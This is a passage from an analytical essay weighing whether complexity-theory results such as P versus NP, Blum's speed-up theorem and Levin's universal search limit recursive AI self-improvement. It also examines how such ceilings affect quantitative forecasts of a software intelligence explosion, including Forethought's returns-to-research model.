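*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists more than a dozen possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement. One depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems can only ever be solved approximately. Yampolskiy infers that better solutions would have to come from more hardware instead of higher intelligence. This doesn't follow, because a better approximation method is also software, and P ≠ NP doesn't imply that we already know the best one.

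Matt Mahoney identified another obstacle, which applies to programs that write their own successors without outside input. The first version and the number n determine the nth version. The nth version's shortest description is therefore only about log₂ n bits longer than the first's, or about 20 bits longer after a million rounds. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

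But the length of a description is a poor measure of ability. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, started from the rules of Go and a learning procedure and became far better than any person by playing against itself. That took a lot of computation but hardly any new information.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave intelligently. A forum post, *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, replies that a self-improving system needs to analyse only the programs it is considering, and can discard any it can't analyse. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem, though testing whether a new version is better overall remains difficult.

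Finally, Yampolskiy offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve some problem but can rewrite itself into one that does. Then it can solve the problem by rewriting itself, which contradicts the assumption that it can't. The proof counts a program as already able to do whatever it could do after rewriting itself, so an AI that made itself a thousand times faster wouldn't count as having improved.

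### Benthall on the limits of prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from the premise that becoming more intelligent partly means predicting better. The paper models a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what the predictor believes before seeing any data) with the data. Such a predictor can improve in four ways:

- It can apply the rule more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
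- It can calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware.
- A better prior would help, but thinking alone can't provide one, because the prior is what the predictor starts with.
- Better data would also help, but the predictor has to get it from the outside world.

Benthall concludes that changes to algorithms alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, but concedes that the argument isn't decisive.

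The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to a rich set of hypotheses takes far more computation than anyone has, so every practical learner approximates it. Better approximations can make learning much more efficient. The switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced the training compute needed at the scale of 2023 models by a factor of 352, according to the estimate in the previous section. In Benthall's scheme, that gain would count as a better approximation or a better prior, and developers found it by testing designs on data.

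### Worst cases and exact answers

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, breaks the general argument into premises and disputes most of them. The first premise is that the tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or worse. A proof of NP-hardness concerns methods that give a perfect answer for every possible input. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet programs have found the shortest tour for an instance with 85,900 cities. For another with 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length.

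Another forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, similarly argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, because the theory's results mainly concern fully general solutions. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people who don't look for hard problems will rarely meet one they can't solve.

Approximation has limits too, and AI recently helped to establish some of them. The Max-Cut problem asks how to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Theorists had shown that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true, and OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can improve the guarantee. This limit applies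 to the worst case, and programs can do better on many real networks.

Hardness matters most when an opponent chooses the problem. Adams points to cryptography, where designers choose hard problems for attackers to solve. However, the security of common encryption methods depends on problems such as factoring large numbers, which aren't known to be NP-complete, so P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that these methods are safe. Aaronson expects AI to find some algorithms that break encryption now in use.

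### Choosing an easier problem

A designer can also change the problem. One of Gwern's examples is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker. The owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself.

The graph colouring in the forum argument offers an example from software. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has to assign a program's values to a processor's few registers, its fastest storage. Values needed at the same time can't share a register, so this amounts to colouring a network in which such values are linked. For arbitrary networks, the problem is NP-complete. Around 2005, several researchers noticed that if the compiler first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, the network has a structure that makes it easy to colour with the fewest colours. Related tasks remain hard, such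 as deciding which values to move to memory when there aren't enough registers, but compilers handle them well enough with rules of thumb.

An AI that improves AI has even more freedom, because it needs only a model that performs better and can choose among architectures, training methods and data to get one. Nobody has shown that every way of doing this requires solving a computationally hard problem.

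### How high the limit might be

Even a real limit on self-improvement could lie far above human ability. Gwern quotes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, which assumes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Naam concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would already produce an AI 100 per cent as intelligent.

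The calculation also leaves out what the team has already achieved. If people with an ability of 1 could build an AI with an ability of 2, then by the same square rule, that AI could build one with an ability of 2.8 in the same time. The next AI would reach 3.4. Even if every generation started from scratch, the sequence would level off at 4, which is four times the ability of the original team.

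Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Chess and Go, extended to boards of any size, are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, but programs still beat the best human players. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would limit people as much as machines, so an AI would need only better rules of thumb than ours to outperform us.

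### Problems with no fastest program

A ceiling assumes that a task has a minimum running time. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have none. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem for which, whenever one program takes t steps, another takes at most log₂ t, for all inputs beyond some size. The second program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end.

Blum's proof constructs such a problem by choosing the correct answer for one input at a time. For each input, it runs programs from a list of all possible programs, each for a limited number of steps. It picks the earliest program in the list that finishes in time and hasn't already been ruled out, and rules it out by making the correct answer the opposite of that program's answer. Programs early in the list get far more steps, so an early program is eventually ruled out unless it is very slow.

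The obvious solver repeats this construction and spends most of its time on the early programs. Because the construction rules out each program at most once, a faster solver can store a table of what happened to the first thousand programs and skip them from then on. A table for the first million makes the solver faster still, and a longer table is always possible.

Blum's result does not guarantee endless self-improvement, because no general method can produce the tables, and the speed-up may begin only at input sizes that no computer could store. Blum also designed the problem specifically to have this property. Many useful problems, such as sorting by comparisons, have a proven lower bound that known methods nearly reach. Matrix multiplication has a mild form of the speed-up property, because the new polynomial schemes approach the exponent 9/4 only gradually, and for each scheme there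 is another that is faster on large enough matrices.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin showed that, for any problem whose answers are quick to check, a program called universal search is at least as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program that is ℓ bits long about 2^(−ℓ) of the running time. It checks each answer these programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

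If a program of 1,000 bits solves the problem in t steps, universal search needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × t steps, plus checking time. The factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, stays the same however large the input is, so theorists who ignore constant factors can call the search optimal. This optimality doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because the answers to Blum's problems aren't quick to check.

Levin's result implies that if P = NP, anyone could already write down a polynomial-time program that finds solutions to SAT formulas, although it would be far too slow to use.

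In practice, improving on universal search means reducing the constant. Yampolskiy describes universal search as a theoretically optimal but infeasible route to self-improvement. A human programmer or a system like AlphaEvolve does much better by trying promising programs first. Neither Blum's theorem nor Levin's limits how good an AI could become at choosing which programs to try.

### P versus NP in December 2026

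P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow sees no good approach. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, which also required ruling out infinitely many possibilities.

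Aaronson is more hopeful about a proof of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96 per cent when AI systems proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. A day later, after the proof that ω is 9/4, he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

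Experts' forecasts in this field have recently been poor. Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he expected a proof of the unique games conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he admits he had never considered that anyone would prove 9/4 optimal.

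Neither answer to P versus NP would settle whether self-improvement must stall. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could hold while solvers work well on the problems people care about. P ≠ NP is also compatible with an algorithm that solves SAT with n variables in n^(log₂ log₂ n) steps. That number grows faster than any fixed power of n, but for a million variables it is only about n^4.3.

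### What the proof of VP ≠ VNP adds

VP versus VNP is an arithmetic version of P versus NP. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, both add up every product of n entries with one from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Those signs allow enough cancellation to compute the determinant in polynomial time. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations.

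In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this conjecture on 23 November 2026. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit size must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which is faster than any polynomial. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the lower bound for a matrix with 4,096 rows would be about 190 million operations, only 11 times its number of entries. The known method would take about 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ operations.

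The proof doesn't extend to P versus NP because ordinary computers can do more than arithmetic circuits. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the circuits must produce the right formula for every kind of number. A computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way. Varun Kanade of Oxford also thinks that P versus NP will need new mathematical methods, according to Zhang Jiaxin's *Two AI Companies Announce Proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the Same Day* (2026).

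The theorem doesn't lower any of the ceilings on AI software either, since transformers don't compute permanents. It also applies only to computing the permanent exactly. If no entry of the matrix is negative, a randomised method published in the early 2000s can approximate the permanent as closely as desired in polynomial time.

The proof matters more as a sign that strong lower bounds are within reach. Theorists had worried that known methods could never prove them. According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to avoid one of the main obstacles by using diagonalization, which means building a problem that each program on a list fails to solve, as in Blum's theorem. Some of the very large headrooms in earlier sections exist only because nobody has proved a better bound, so similar proofs could shrink them.

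### Do AI's own discoveries favour either side?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, as Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026). Finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP could collect all seven Millennium Prizes, by using the result to find the other six proofs. AI has since solved some of those problems without relying on P = NP. This is strong evidence against the claim that worst-case hardness must stop AI research, although OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received.

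Supporters of the argument can point out that AI has proved ceilings as well as found algorithms. The new algorithms have had little practical value so far. Fortnow predicts that the method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat today's SAT solvers, which learn a new rule from every dead end they reach. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the lowest-weight sets of links that connect every point in a network. They credit AI with the main ideas. The algorithm solved a problem open for decades, but the factor it removed from the running time was at most about 4 for any network that fits in a computer.

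These results show that AI can do the kind of research that, according to the argument, would be too hard, but not that such research makes AI much faster. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* suggests that an AI would first find many easy improvements and then struggle, because finding efficient algorithms can itself take enormous effort. Complexity theory doesn't determine how quickly that effort would grow.

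## What do these ceilings do to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion?

Forecasters estimate the pace of AI research from how much research past improvements took, not from complexity theory, and assume that roughly the same pattern will continue. In these forecasts, a ceiling on software limits how far progress can go, and it may slow progress long before software reaches it.

### The growth model

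The central quantity is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling efficiency requires multiplying total research by 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would also take 1.78 times as long as the one before. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. The next doubling then takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

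Forethought illustrates this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. The first doubling needs two papers, which one system writes in two months. If the second doubling needs three papers, two systems write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into eight months. If the number triples each time instead, the second doubling takes three months and the third takes four and a half.

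Since no real program can double its efficiency forever, forecasters add a ceiling.

### Forethought's inputs

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI has taken over all AI research, with the stock of chips held constant. It estimates r by starting from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, and then making five adjustments.

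| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training, for example through better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods that work only at a new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Some easy improvements will be gone before full automation | 1.2 |

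*Forethought's median estimates, which it rounds at each step.*

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which is from one third of the median to three times the median. Small changes to the steps can move r across the critical value of 1. For example, the first adjustment treats a doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the later adjustments changed r by the same proportions, r would end at about 1.0 using 1.7 and about 1.5 using 2.5.

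For the ceiling, Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate the research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, four OOMs more than its estimate for human learning. Allowing for error, it puts this gap at two to six OOMs and adds four to ten for improvements beyond human learning. The total is 6 to 16 OOMs. (Forethought's figure of 12 in the first section starts from a larger training run.)

The simulation also needs a starting speed. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and estimates that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Sampling from all these ranges gives the headline probabilities.

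| Progress, measured in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The years in the table measure combined progress from chips and software. Forethought assumes that each supplied half of recent progress, so matching three years of combined progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

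### Three ceilings compared

How much the ceiling's height matters depends on how r changes as efficiency rises towards it. The table compares three ceilings, assuming that each doubling of efficiency doubles research labour.

| Ceiling | Doublings | Time to reach it if r stays at 1.2 | Final pace | Improvement in the same time if r falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 8 times |
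| 6 OOMs | 19.9 | 8.2 | 10 | 550 times |
| 16 OOMs | 53.2 | 9.1 | 460 | 14,000 times |

*Times are multiples of the first doubling, and the final pace is a multiple of the starting pace. The last column lowers r by the same amount after every doubling.*

If r stays at 1.2, raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs hardly changes how long the explosion lasts, because the extra ten OOMs together take less time than the first doubling.

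Forethought instead lowers r steadily so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, which is 1 OOM if the ceiling is at 6 and 2.7 OOMs if it is at 16. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last. The pace peaks at 1.3 times its starting value with the lower ceiling and 1.8 times with the higher one, instead of reaching 10 and 460 times. With a ceiling at 16 OOMs, covering the first eight takes about 42 times as long as the first doubling. A distant ceiling can therefore affect progress from the start, but only if r falls in this way. Forethought acknowledges that r might fall much sooner, or stay high until software is within one OOM of the limit.

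Progress accelerates even less in the paper's own simulation. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and share the same chips, so its median assumption is that doubling their number raises the pace by only 23 per cent. With r at 1.2, each software doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, rather than 0.89. If r also falls, the pace never rises more than 8 per cent above its starting value with the lower ceiling, or 20 per cent with the higher one. At the median values, most of the speed-up comes from the eightfold jump when AI takes over the research. Making ten years of progress in one year usually requires a higher r and a ceiling more than ten OOMs away.

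### The combined headroom in execution

The earlier sections found headroom in kernels, communication, number formats and decoding. The gains from any two of these can be multiplied only if achieving one leaves the other available. Faster kernels and less waiting between chips both raise a training run's utilisation, so the table counts them together. The table omits Strassen's method because each step loses a bit of precision, and 4-bit formats have almost none to lose.

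| Source of the speed-up | Well-run system | Poorly run system |
|---|---|---|
| Training: raising utilisation to 80% | 1.1 (from 70%) | 3.8 (from 21%) |
| Training: weight products in 4 bits | 1.8 (from 8 bits) | 3.0 (from 16 bits) |
| **Training, combined** | **2** | **11** |
| Decoding: reaching full memory bandwidth | 1.25 (from 80%) | 2 (from 50%) |
| Decoding: 4-bit weights | 1 (already in use) | 3.6 (from 16 bits) |
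| Decoding: drafting several tokens ahead | 1.6 (better drafts) | 3 (no drafting yet) |
| **Decoding, combined** | **2** | **22** |

*Upper limits on present chips, calculated from figures in earlier sections. The decoding figures are for a single user with a short context.*

Amdahl's law limits the gain from 4-bit training. If the example model trains on texts of 8,192 tokens and attention stays in 16 bits, making the multiplications by weights four times as fast speeds up training by a factor of 3.0 overall. The law also limits decoding. If a server spends half its time on overhead and only the weights shrink, cutting the data it reads by a factor of 3.6 makes decoding only 1.6 times as fast. The table assumes that engineers remove the overhead too.

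The training and decoding speedups don't multiply, because they apply to different work. The combined execution headroom is therefore a factor of about 2 to 22, or 0.3 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The true range is probably lower, because reducing precision can make a model worse and drafting helps less on busy servers.

These limits come from present chips and known methods, and the proven ceiling is much higher. If all the weight products in a training run were of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the ceiling would be the schoolbook method's headroom of 1,024 divided by the run's utilisation and by the 89 per cent share of weight products. That gives about 1,600 for the well-run system and 5,500 for the poorly run one, or 3.2 to 3.7 OOMs, assuming exact products and unchanged number formats.

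Both ranges are below the 6 to 16 OOMs that Forethought expects, but they don't contradict that estimate, because it concerns learning efficiency. Execution gains would add to it, and an extra 0.3 to 1.3 OOMs would extend the distance to the ceiling by 2 to 22 per cent.

If execution were the only source of progress, though, the explosion would be small. A 22-fold ceiling allows four and a half doublings. Even if r stayed at 1.2, progress would be only 1.7 times as fast at the end as at the start.

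These ceilings affect how to interpret early signs of acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed. They also consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. As with Amdahl's law, improving only one of them soon does little to reduce the total.

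AI is expected to help most where results are easy to check, as in making inference faster, and less in designing architectures, where results are harder to check. Execution has many easily checked tasks, but its ceiling is low. AI could therefore produce a burst of progress that ends when execution reaches that ceiling, unless AI has also become good at improving how models learn.

### Current estimates of r

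Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the widest 90 per cent interval ran from 0.38 to 2.7.

Chan and colleagues averaged the three fields and calculated that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nine doublings make a 512-fold improvement, which far exceeds the practical headroom in execution. If improvement were capped at 22-fold, progress would become only 3.3 times as fast under the same formula.

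Their model accelerates much faster than Forethought's, mainly because it assumes that adding researchers speeds up progress more. In the averaged estimates, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.23 times in Forethought's median case. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate work. If we keep the average r of about 1.4 but use Forethought's assumption, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the last, instead of 76 per cent.

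Chan and colleagues also list several ways the estimates of r could be wrong. The data come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people publishing in a field, which could bias the result either way. They argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

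Cunningham and colleagues address the question with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that training efficiency and research input, which includes chips as well as people, have both roughly tripled each year, a return of about 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the index. For progress to accelerate on its own, each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, about 60 per cent of the feedback needed, though they add that the feedback has been getting stronger. Two of them work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and in a note it published (METR, 2026) they call the calibration "very loose". They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

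Companies' own figures show how quickly AI is taking over research, but not how much progress the extra research produces. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

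These figures don't imply a high r. On a steady growth path, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency tripled every year, the estimate of r would be 1 if research input also tripled, but 0.5 if it grew ninefold.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research could grow quickly, but the supply of chips they need to test their ideas could not. Epoch AI argues that if research needs both labour and computing power, acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. It knows of no good estimate of how strong this effect is.

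One common formula combines labour L and computing power C as (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and C stays at 1, the result approaches 2⁵, or 32, as L grows without limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* therefore gives a maximum speed-up of about 30, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. This limits the pace of research but not how good software can become.

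A critic of this formula points out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The reply is that the scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but if the largest runs grow just as fast, researchers can't do any more experiments close to that size.

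The evidence is mixed on whether AI research needs large experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, thought a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by only 40 per cent.

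If computing power is the main constraint, the execution ceilings matter more. Faster code lets researchers run more experiments of every size, including the largest, but the combined training headroom limits this gain to a factor of between 2 and 11.

### A floor on generation time

In the simple growth model, every small improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers may have to train a new model before they benefit from an improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, calls the time one cycle of this feedback loop takes the "generation time".

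Ord proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generations take 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. The same is true if generation time has a minimum above zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

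Forecasters already expect a ceiling to prevent infinite progress, but a minimum generation time can slow progress while efficiency is still well below that ceiling. Suppose r stays at 1.2, each generation doubles efficiency, and no generation can take less than half as long as the first. Generations reach this minimum after six doublings, and growth is exponential from then on. Improving efficiency by 16 orders of magnitude then takes about 28 times as long as the first doubling, compared with about 9 times without the minimum.

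Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through roughly three stages: faster than exponential while automation shortened the self-improvement loop, then exponential at machine speed, then levelling off near a ceiling. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

The combined training headroom could shorten a three-month run to between about eight days and six weeks on the same chips. A much shorter generation would require training runs that take less computation, improvements that need no retraining, or more chips. Forethought tested a version of its model in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training. Each time the pace doubles, they need one extra doubling of software to halve the training time. The headline probabilities hardly changed, but this version sets no fixed minimum run length.

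### How uncertain is the distance to the limits?

Forethought calls its ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty". The two to six OOMs up to human learning at least rest on a comparison with a known learner. For the rest, Forethought multiplied guesses about how much a better learner could gain:

- 10 to 100,000 times from more training data, because the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but receives only about 10⁹ seconds of experience in 30 years
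- 3 to 10 times from spending more time on relevant material
- 3 to 300 times from better-quality data
- 3 to 100 times from escaping the brain's physical constraints
- 3 to 10 times from combining the strengths of different people
- 3 to 30 times from a better learning algorithm
- 3 to 10 times from better coordination between copies

The low ends multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ends to about 14. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, although the brain may follow a completely different rule. It alone spans four OOMs, about three times the largest combined headroom in execution.

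Documented gains are far smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three orders of magnitude. Forethought found no example of a much larger gain.

Other forecasters disagree about both how far and how fast an explosion could go. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that one could last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress, which is the tenfold ceiling in the earlier table, where software doubles only 3.3 times. Forethought expects at least several OOMs. The AI Futures Project's forecast for *AI 2027* relies less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Its median scenario is faster than Forethought's, and Forethought gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an even faster explosion.
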